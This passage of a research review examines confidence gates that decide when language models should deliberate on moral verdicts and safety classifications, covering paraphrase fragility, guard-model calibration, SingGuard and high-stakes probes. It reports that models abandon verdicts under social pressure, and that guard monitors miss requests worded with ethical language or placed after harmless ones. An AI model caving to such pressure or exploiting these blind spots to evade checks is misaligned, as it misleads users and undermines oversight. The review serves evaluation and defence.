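The 41.2% holds up better, because counting changed answers doesn't require knowing the right one. The comparison with facts needs a correction, because all the factual answers in the table were correct and so probably better founded, whereas the moral answers would be a mixture of good and bad if the labels were uninformative. Still, if a fifth of the confident factual answers had been wrong and half of those had flipped, the factual rate would have risen from 19% to only about 25%. A shared bias toward one letter would be a bigger problem, because a probability of 0.9 might then reflect that bias instead of confidence in a verdict. Running the same items with the options swapped would show whether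 this happened.

Reasoning made the models more compliant. When they had to write one or two sentences before answering, with an instruction to ignore irrelevant social noise, they abandoned 50.7% of the moral answers that had matched the labels, up from 37.1%. In a test without the length limit, GPT-4o abandoned 56.0% of its answers when the note cited experts, compared with about 10% when it answered directly. In about four-fifths of the moral chains of thought that the researchers classified, the model used the note's claim as part of its argument. Triggering deliberate reasoning because a user is pushing for one verdict could therefore make the model more likely to adopt that verdict.

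### The same story told differently

Studies of rewording avoid the problem with labels because they only test whether a verdict stays the same. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Some versions had small edits, such as an added sentence about the weather. Some retold the story without the forum's jargon, in the first or third person. Others added a persuasive remark, such as the narrator's claim that everyone had taken their side. Four models then decided who was at fault.

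In a separate test, the researchers left 100 posts unchanged but either asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions to the system message, which sets a model's task before the user writes anything. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed. Its first column shows how often three runs on the original post did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Same post again | Small edits | New point of view | Persuasive remark | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
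|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% |

Small edits made little difference beyond ordinary variation between runs, but retelling a post from a new point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Some of this change may come from the instructions, which the researchers adapted to each kind of retelling. GPT-4.1 shows the risk of relying on a confidence gate most clearly. It was the most consistent model when given the same post again, so a gate based on agreement among repeated answers would have given it a high confidence score, yet moving its instructions changed 39% of its verdicts.

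In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. His actions were the same in both versions, though a reader might reasonably count his lack of self-doubt against him. Across all the rewritten posts, 58% of the changed verdicts reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

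Confidence partly predicted which verdicts would change. On 200 posts, the researchers measured how widely a model's verdicts varied over 14 runs and how often rewriting the post changed the verdict the model had given in a separate run. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Rewriting changed an estimated 15% to 25% of verdicts where the 14 runs were nearly unanimous, and 35% to 55% where they varied a lot. A gate based on repeated answers would therefore flag the verdicts more likely to change but miss many others that would also change.

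A confident tone was a worse guide to whether a verdict would survive rewording. Third-person retellings changed 27.3% of verdicts, more than any other rewriting, but they also led models to use more words like "clearly" and "definitely" in their explanations and fewer like "perhaps".

The wording of a yes-or-no question can reverse a model's moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People tend to prefer doing nothing to acting, and the models showed this omission bias more strongly. The models were also biased towards answering "no". 404 Media illustrates this second bias with someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias says no when asked whether to leave the call and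 help, but also says no when asked whether to stay on the call. According to PsyPost, the human participants showed no bias towards "no".

Some apparent changes of mind are refusals or answers to a different question. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found that 99% of GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem were utilitarian when the question was whether an act was morally permissible. The rate was far lower when the question began "Should I", because the request for advice triggered refusals. The two questions also differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

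### Do choices follow the stakes?

A moral verdict should change when something morally important changes, but not when only the wording does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans tested both requirements in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. Their scenarios included a smart-home assistant that can recommend a more expensive product, an agent that detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for legal review, and a financial company's agent that must choose between answering a customer's question about data and linking to the privacy policy. Each scenario had five levels of stakes and five paraphrases, and they ran every combination 100 times on each of nine models.

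Averaged over the paraphrases, most models either held their position or moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose. Only five of the 27 model-scenario pairs scored below 0.9 on a measure where 1 means no reversals. In the chemical scenario, every model that wasn't already intervening almost every time intervened more often as the threatened damage grew.

Results for individual paraphrases were much less orderly than the averages. For eight of the nine models, the rate of action differed by more than 50 percentage points between two paraphrases with the same stakes in at least one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest gap was 99 points, so it acted in nearly every run under one wording and in almost none under another. An escalation gate scores one case in one wording, so its result can still depend on the wording even when the average is orderly. The test used three scripted scenarios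 and forced a choice between two actions, so it can't show how common such gaps are in ordinary use.

### Agreement across paraphrases as a signal

These results suggest that the system could measure confidence differently, by giving the model the same case in several wordings and counting how often the verdict is the same. MoralChoice measured consistency in a similar way, with six question forms.

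Suppose the system asks about the roommate in five wordings. Three ask whether to stay on the call and two ask whether to leave it. The model answers "no" to each with probability 0.95. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the fast answer to any of them. Running one wording five times usually wouldn't help, because all five answers would be the same 77% of the time.

The system has to translate the answers into actions before comparing them. As words, the five answers agree perfectly. As advice, three tell the person to leave the call and two tell them to stay, so agreement is 0.6 and the gate escalates. The average probability of advising them to leave is

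(3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.59

A model that gave leaving a probability of 0.59 under every wording would have the same average, although it would be undecided instead of inconsistent. The stability score that Libert and colleagues use separates the two. For one case and five wordings, leaving out their correction for sampling noise, it is

S = 1 − √(variance between wordings / 0.30)

where 0.30 is the largest variance that five probabilities can have. The inconsistent model has a variance of 0.243 and a stability of 0.10, while the undecided model has a stability of 1. Both cases should go to deliberation, but for the inconsistent model it could start from a neutral description of the two actions.

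The number of wordings matters. If a share q of all reasonable wordings leads to one verdict and the rest lead to the other, then k wordings chosen at random all agree with probability

q^k + (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.6, two wordings get the same answer 52% of the time and five do 9% of the time. With q = 0.9, five still get the same answer 59% of the time, so a flip that only a few wordings cause will often go unnoticed. The kind of rewording also matters. Five versions that differ only in the weather would probably all get the same answer, and a bias towards "no" stays hidden unless some questions are reversed.

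Some disagreements will be false alarms, because a paraphrase can change the case by accident. Two reviewers judged that all 100 of the rewritten Reddit posts they checked kept the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that changing the point of view can subtly alter who seems responsible or how close the people seem, which may matter morally. Neither they nor Libert and colleagues tested agreement across paraphrases as a trigger for deliberation.

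Moral verdicts may also remain unstable when models deliberate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four reasoning models on 1,200 original and rewritten posts under different prompt formats, and 19.4% of verdicts changed, compared with 22% to 28% for the standard models. Reconsidering a verdict was a sign of a fragile case, but it didn't produce a stable answer. When the chains of thought reconsidered the verdict under all three formats, the final verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they reconsidered it under none.

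Agreement across paraphrases can't reveal a mistake that every wording produces. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer a direct answer, and its scores imply nearly perfect stability. Libert and colleagues then added facts that made one option clearly better. In one version, the legal team had found errors in the internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Claude sometimes insisted on disclosing the details anyway. In this scenario, it chose the worse option in more than a quarter of all the cases with added facts.

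### Asking a second model

A second model can reveal a tendency that the first one shows however the question is worded. The system would ask both models and deliberate when their verdicts differ. Some evidence suggests that models disagree more on difficult cases. The reasoning models agreed with one another 24.6% of the time on the Reddit posts where they reconsidered the verdict most often in their chains of thought, compared with 81.7% on the posts where they reconsidered it least.

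The weakness of this signal is shared error. Suppose two models each judge 1,000 cases with two possible verdicts, and each makes 100 mistakes.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to deliberation | 180 | 100 |
| Cases accepted | 820 | 900 |
| Wrong answers among them | 10 | 50 |

When the two models share mistakes, the gate accepts five times as many wrong answers and sends fewer cases to deliberation. An operator who watched only the agreement rate would think this pair was more reliable.

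Models from different companies share some biases. Cheung and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and PsyPost reports that the biases appeared across models. If all the models lean towards "no", adding another model to the gate won't reveal that bias.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, measured agreement on a related task. They used a forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, read 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had succeeded and one that had not, and judged every reply separately while playing the role of the original poster. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

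κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 between models and the people who wrote the posts, and from 0.19 to 0.55 between pairs of models. The models also relied on some of the same misleading cues. They favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new.

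Chen and colleagues conclude that the models share a way of judging that differs from people's. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the human label records whether one person changed their mind, and the models knew that person only from a single post. Outside readers, like the models, might agree with one another more than with the poster. Predicting persuasion also differs from judging right and wrong, although the models did no better or worse on posts about values than on posts about facts. The study supports the general worry that models share errors, but it doesn't show how large the shared error is for moral verdicts.

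A system can also combine several models' scores instead of waiting for a disagreement. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, had four models, and later five, rate 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under five moral theories. Like Skorski and Landowska, they infer the hidden true answers and each rater's reliability together, but from scores instead of labels. The scores combine as

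odds that the act is acceptable = prior odds × Π [f₁(a) / f₀(a)]

where a is a model's score, f₁(a) is how likely that model is to give this score to an acceptable act, and f₀(a) is the same for an unacceptable one.

Suppose GPT-4o mini scores an act at 0.65 and Llama 2 13B scores it at 0.40. Using Yuan and colleagues' estimated values, the first score multiplies the odds by about 4.3 and the second by about 0.61. Even odds then become 2.6 to one, a probability of 0.72, whereas a plain average of the scores would be 0.53. GPT-4o mini counts for more because its scores separate the two kinds of act more clearly.

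Reliability here means how well a model's scores fit the pattern that the group produces. GPT-4o mini may have had an advantage because it also wrote the summaries that all the models read. When the researchers added a fake model that scored every case 0 or 1 at random, the plain average drifted towards its scores, but their method kept its influence small. This protects the result from careless judges, but if most of the models share a moral mistake, the one that avoids it will look unreliable and lose influence.

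The formula also treats the models' mistakes as independent. If three models each favour an act by four to one, their combined odds are 64 to one, or a probability of 98%, but if all three learned the same bias, the probability should be nearer 80%. A gate with a 90% threshold would accept the verdict at 98% and escalate it at 80%.

Models from one family don't always agree, however. Yuan and colleagues combined four versions of Llama and found only a weak consensus, and training the least typical version towards that consensus did not bring it closer. An operator therefore can't reliably judge how many mistakes two models share from the fact that they have the same developer. The operator can measure the overlap directly on moral cases whose answers are not in dispute, but the overlap may differ on contested cases.

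## Does escalating on low confidence work in practice?

A confidence signal can rank errors well and still be a poor trigger for deliberation, because the result also depends on how deliberation changes the answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the two together in three open models that can answer with or without a chain of thought (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen3). They used seven sets of questions about common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and logic, none of which was designed to test moral judgment.

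### A direct test on questions with known answers

The researchers compared four signals: the margin between the two most probable tokens, the perplexity of the fast answer, P(True) and stated confidence. To set a threshold, they took a random tenth of the questions and found the setting that used the least compute while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of that achieved by reasoning about every question. They then applied that threshold to the remaining questions, and repeated the procedure 100 times with different samples.

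The table shows the best signal for each model. The accuracy of a random gate follows from the accuracies with and without reasoning.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without reasoning | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy with reasoning on every question | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Best signal | Margin | P(True) | P(True) |
| Share of questions the gate escalated | 68% | 74% | 91% |
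| Accuracy with the gate | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy of a random gate that escalates as many | 71.7% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Share the oracle escalated | 46% | 32% | 42% |
| Accuracy of the oracle | 85.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the margin gate skipped reasoning on about a third of the questions and reduced accuracy by less than a point. A random gate would have reduced it by about eight points. But the oracle gate, which triggers reasoning exactly when the fast answer is wrong, used reasoning on far fewer questions and still scored about five points higher than reasoning on every question.

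No signal worked on all three models. Margin and perplexity did well on GPT-OSS-20B, but the Qwen models' scores bunched so tightly that the procedure escalated every question. P(True) was the best signal for both Qwen models, yet it often did worse than random escalation on GPT-OSS-20B. Stated confidence saved almost no reasoning on any model, because it led to escalation on at least 98.9% of questions. Operators therefore have to test several signals on the model they will use.

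These results also show how often reasoning repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, 45.9% of the fast answers were wrong, and the oracle's accuracy implies that reasoning repaired about two-thirds of them. Reasoning about everything scored 5.1 points below the oracle, so it must also have spoiled about 9% of the right answers. For the Qwen models, reasoning repaired about 62% and spoiled 6% to 8%. The worked example of 1,000 moral cases assumed 60% and 5%, which is realistic for questions of this kind. But it also assumed that 80% of the fast answers were right, which is higher than in these results. When a third or more of the fast answers are wrong, even a perfect gate has to escalate often.

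On GPT-OSS-20B, the margin gate skipped reasoning on a third of the questions but saved only 65 tokens per question, compared with the 483 saved by answering every question directly. The saving was small because the gate mostly skipped reasoning on questions where the model would have reasoned only briefly.

Most of the wasted reasoning came from escalating questions the model had already answered correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B, 26.5% of questions went to reasoning although the fast answer was already right. For Qwen3-8B, 50.8% did. On a question about where you would put a glass after drinking from it, the model's fast answer, the dishwasher, was correct, but its P(True) was only 0.59, which triggered a chain of thought that reached the same answer. The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer that reasoning would have fixed, occurred on only about 1.3% of questions. That figure is low partly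 because the researchers chose thresholds that lowered accuracy by no more than about a point.

The savings also depended on the subject. On general knowledge, some commonsense questions and a set of multistep reasoning problems, the two larger models matched the accuracy of reasoning on every question with 30% to 50% fewer tokens. On school arithmetic, direct answers were wrong so often that skipping the reasoning could save few tokens. On graduate-level science, the oracle showed that savings were possible, but the signals did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to achieve them.

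Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested a gate that needs no labelled answers. It compares each new confidence score with those of earlier questions and escalates, for example, anything in the lowest 30%. The results were close to those of thresholds set using all the scores, although they varied more. The gate keeps compute use predictable, but in the long run it escalates 30% of cases, however hard or easy they are overall.

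### Gates that learn when to deliberate

A confidence gate estimates whether the fast answer is right but ignores whether deliberation would do better. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkSwitcher*, trained a gate to estimate both. For each mathematics problem in their training data, a reasoning model wrote several short chains of thought and several long ones, and the researchers recorded what share of each reached the right answer. A small network then learned to predict the two shares from the model's internal representation of the question. The system uses long reasoning when

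predicted accuracy with long reasoning − predicted accuracy with short reasoning ≥ τ

Suppose τ is 0.1. If a problem's predicted chance of success is 0.80 with long reasoning and 0.40 with short, it gets long reasoning. If the predictions are 0.06 and 0.05, it gets short reasoning, because the model will probably fail either way. A confidence gate would have escalated both problems.

A 7-billion-parameter model that used long reasoning on every problem averaged 64.6% accuracy across seven mathematics tests and used 7,617 tokens per problem. With the trained gate, it scored 62.8% and used 5,405 tokens, 29% fewer. Random switching scored 58.9%, even though it used more tokens than the gate (5,918).

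Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, used a simpler training target for factual questions. They labelled a question as needing slow thinking if the model's direct answer was wrong. Slow thinking in their system is a search through alternative sentences, guided by a model that scores them. Like confidence, this target doesn't distinguish questions that slow thinking would help with from questions that the model would get wrong in either mode.

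These experiments don't show whether trained gates beat confidence gates, since they used different models, questions and kinds of reasoning. Training a gate also requires answers marked right or wrong. On contested cases, a gate trained on individual annotators' verdicts could learn that deliberation doesn't improve accuracy, because deliberation predicts a random annotator's verdict no better than a fast answer does. The gate would then skip deliberation even when deliberating might reveal a consideration the fast answer missed.

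### How reliable is a guard model's confidence?

Safety classification is closer to moral judgment than trivia is, and a guard model's confidence is easy to measure because its verdict is a single word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine open guard models on twelve datasets. When the models judged users' requests, their average expected calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. When they judged assistants' responses, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, so a gate that escalated only below 90% would have accepted most of these models' verdicts.

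Calibration also depended on which assistant had written the response. For responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), one guard's ECE was 3.0% when Qwen wrote them and 30.1% when Solar did. A threshold that works for one assistant may therefore fail if the operator switches to another.

A high ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. On jailbreak requests, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% but an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged. An F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86.6% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 points of the calibration error. The rest must come from right answers given with too little confidence. A gate would deliberate unnecessarily on these cases, but they wouldn't cause it to let errors through.

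Liu and colleagues also found a problem that better calibration might not fix. They replaced the assistant's response with a single space, so it contained nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the user's request was harmless but only 16.4% when the request was harmful. Its output depended largely on the request, although its task was to classify the response. In such a case, even a confidence of 0.95 could be about the request rather than the response.

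Simple corrections helped only a little. Contextual calibration, for example, runs the guard on an input with no content and corrects for whichever verdict it leans towards. This lowered Llama Guard's average ECE on requests from 28.5% to 25.8%, but raised the average for another guard, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 33.3% on responses. The study did not measure AUROC, so it doesn't show how well the guards' confidence separated their wrong verdicts from their correct ones.

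At least one newer guard does much better. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, introduced ResponseGuard, which reads a request, a response and any image and returns a probability of harm without generating text. Its ECE was 4.3%. The error rate was 17.2% across all cases and 5.5% after Na set aside the least confident half, so that half contained about 84% of the errors. This suggests ResponseGuard would make a very good first stage for a gate, but Na did not test how a slower model would handle the cases set aside.

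### SingGuard

Bai, He and colleagues (2026) built and tested both stages in *SingGuard*. Their guard model checks text and images against rules that the operator writes in ordinary language and can change at any time. Suppose a bank forbids its assistant to recommend particular shares, and a customer asks which of two companies to invest in. General safety policies don't prohibit this request, so a guard that relies on what it learned in training would probably classify it as safe.

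In its gated mode, SingGuard works like this:

1. The model reads the rules and the content, then computes the probability that its first word will be "safe" and the probability that it will be "unsafe".
2. The system divides the probability of the more likely verdict by the sum of the two. If "safe" has 0.54 and "unsafe" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, the confidence is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60.
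3. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the system returns the verdict and stops.
4. Otherwise, the model summarises the content and goes through the rules one by one, noting whether the content breaks each rule and what the evidence is. It then gives a final verdict and names any rule that the content breaks.

With only two possible verdicts, the more likely one always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a threshold below that would never trigger reasoning.

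The researchers tested the system on 2,000 examples in four equal groups. The supplied rules led to the same verdict as the guard's default policy in two groups and to the opposite verdict in the other two.

| | Fast verdict only | Gate | Reasoning on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe by default and under the supplied rules | 76.4% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Safe by default and under the supplied rules | 89.2% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
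| Unsafe by default, now allowed | 68.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Safe by default, now forbidden | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Average accuracy | 71.95% | 73.83% | 74.15% |
| Seconds per case | 0.43 | 0.67 | 7.28 |

The gate kept about 85% of the gain from reasoning while using about 4% of the extra time. If the timings apply to this test, the gate escalated between 4% and 9% of the cases, depending on how long an accepted case takes. Escalating the same share of cases at random would have kept only 4% to 9% of the gain, so low confidence must have been a good sign that reasoning could fix a case.

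The exact percentage is uncertain because reasoning about everything gained only 44 correct verdicts in 2,000 and the gate gained about six fewer, so a few different verdicts would change the result noticeably. Bai and colleagues also built the test themselves, using methods similar to those behind their training data. They warn that the confidence score may be poorly calibrated when conditions differ from training, which could happen when the rules change.

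A larger problem is that the reasoning achieved little. On content that new rules had forbidden, the guard was right only 57% of the time even when it reasoned about every case. In the bank's situation, it would miss about four in ten requests the bank wants to block. A better threshold can't fix this, because most of the errors remain after deliberation.

### When the first verdict anchors the reasoning

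In SingGuard, the model gives its verdict before its reasoning. Since a language model predicts each word from the words before it, a response that begins with "safe" is likely to continue with reasons for that verdict, and deliberation can become a defence of the fast answer. Supervised training may have encouraged this, because Bai and colleagues kept only examples in which the opening verdict, the reasoning and the evidence agreed. The model would therefore have been trained to justify first verdicts, with little training in overturning them.

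They tried to reduce the effect with reinforcement learning. Like GRPO, their method reinforces the responses that score above the average of their group. The reward depends on the final answer:

reward = 0.8 × (1 if the verdict is right) + 0.2 × (1 if it names the right rule)

Suppose a response to an unsafe request begins with "safe" but reasons its way to "unsafe" and names the right rule. It earns the full reward, so training would ordinarily reinforce every word, including the mistaken "safe". Bai and colleagues excluded the first word from the update so that training reinforced only the rest of the response.

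Accuracy under changing rules rose from 70.9% after supervised training to 74.15% after this stage. The stage also focused on cases with changed rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from excluding the first word. An operator can also avoid this kind of anchoring with a gate like the one Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, which discards a doubtful fast answer and reruns the question from scratch with reasoning switched on.

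### Does reasoning improve safety verdicts at all?

Under fixed rules, reasoning hardly helped SingGuard. Compared with fast verdicts, it raised average F1 by 0.5 to 0.8 points on images, combinations of images and text, and written requests, but lowered it by 0.7 points on written responses.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by training two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the same 127,465 examples. One version learned to write out its reasoning before the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Averaged over three training runs, the F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, an even smaller model that writes no reasoning, scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation that a reasoning guard needs.

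ResponseGuard's results are more mixed. Its F1 was slightly higher than a larger reasoning guard's on responses (77.3 against 76.6) but lower on requests (75.9 against 78.7), and it took 0.07 seconds per verdict, compared with 10 for the larger guard. Most of the deficit on requests came from images. Na suspects that the model's image-processing component caused this, not the lack of reasoning, but did not test it. The two guards also have different base models, so this comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning than the one with Llama.

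Na argues that reasoning makes so little difference because the guards settle on a verdict before they reason and then justify it. When Na had the reasoning guards write their reasoning again, the verdict changed on about 5% of inputs in the text study, and on 2.5% of text and 7.8% of image inputs in the other study. This alone doesn't prove the point, because sound reasoning would also lead to the same verdict each time. Better evidence comes from a probe of the text guard's activations. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict.

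These two papers have the same sole author, so they are not independent. But SingGuard comes from a different team, and its results under fixed rules support the same conclusion. So in routine safety classification, a gate may detect doubtful cases accurately, but escalating them may not help.

This conclusion may not extend to harder judgments. The reasoning guards that Na tested had at most 3 billion parameters. A single linear measure of LeanGuard's internal representation also separated harmful from harmless content with an AUROC of 0.926, which leaves little for a chain of thought to add. Na expects reasoning to be more useful when a policy takes several steps to apply, when rules interact or when the guard has to look something up. SingGuard's larger gain under changing rules is consistent with this, although it is still modest at 2.2 points.

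Reasoning can also make a model's confidence scores less useful. In the ResponseGuard study, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were practically zero or one. In the LeanGuard study, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content, a reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful content, while LeanGuard caught 44.8%. Operators should therefore be wary of using confidence scores produced after deliberation to decide which cases are doubtful enough to send to a person.

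### Escalating because of the stakes

A system can also deliberate because a mistake would be serious, however confident the model is. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have substantial consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it processes a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled them as high or low stakes.

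On six datasets that differed from the training examples, including medical notes and conversations about mental health, the average AUROC was above 0.91. The best probe performed about as well as separate language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. As few as 32 examples from its intended setting improved the probe considerably.

These figures probably overstate how well the probes work. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers removed the conversations whose stakes it rated as ambiguous. Half of the remaining conversations were high-stakes, which is unlikely in ordinary use. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. If 100 of every 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, a gate using this probe would send 43 of them to deliberation, along with 99 low-stakes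 ones. That is little unnecessary deliberation, but the other 57 high-stakes conversations would get a fast answer. A lower threshold would catch more of them, and even if it wrongly sent 20% of low-stakes conversations to deliberation, the other 80% would still skip it.

The probes sometimes responded to words instead of consequences. One classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". Ethical language lowered the score, so the probe could miss a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering". A harmful request also scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary. Moral questions often contain urgent or ethical language, and a serious one can arise in an ordinary conversation.

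A system could combine stakes and confidence by following the textbook rule that Roitman gives, under which the confidence threshold should rise with the harm a wrong answer would do. It could use a threshold of 0.5 by default and 0.9 whenever the probe flags a conversation. The system would then accept a fast answer with a confidence of 0.85 in the case of the grandmother's scarf but not in the case of the nurse who takes painkillers. McKenzie and colleagues tested a different combination, in which the probe passed the cases it was least sure about to a larger monitoring model. With one such monitor, checking 40% of the cases worked about as well as checking all of them. They did not use the probe to trigger the original model's own reasoning.

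### What about moral dilemmas?

None of these experiments tests a confidence gate on moral dilemmas. SingGuard comes closest, but it applies written rules, whereas the difficulty in a dilemma is often deciding which consideration should take priority.

In Madur's comparison of models with thinking off and on, thinking changed at most 9% of a model's moral verdicts. This puts a rough limit on what such a gate could do. If deliberation changes 5 verdicts in 100, a gate can improve at most 5, even if it catches them all and every change is for the better.

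A direct trial would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would record each model's fast answer, its confidence and its deliberated answer on the same set of dilemmas. They could then calculate how any confidence threshold would have performed and compare it with random escalation, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did. Deciding which fast answers are wrong is harder. For settled cases, a panel's considered verdicts could serve as the standard. For contested ones, the panel could compare the two answers without knowing which came from deliberation, and judge which took better account of the considerations on each side.
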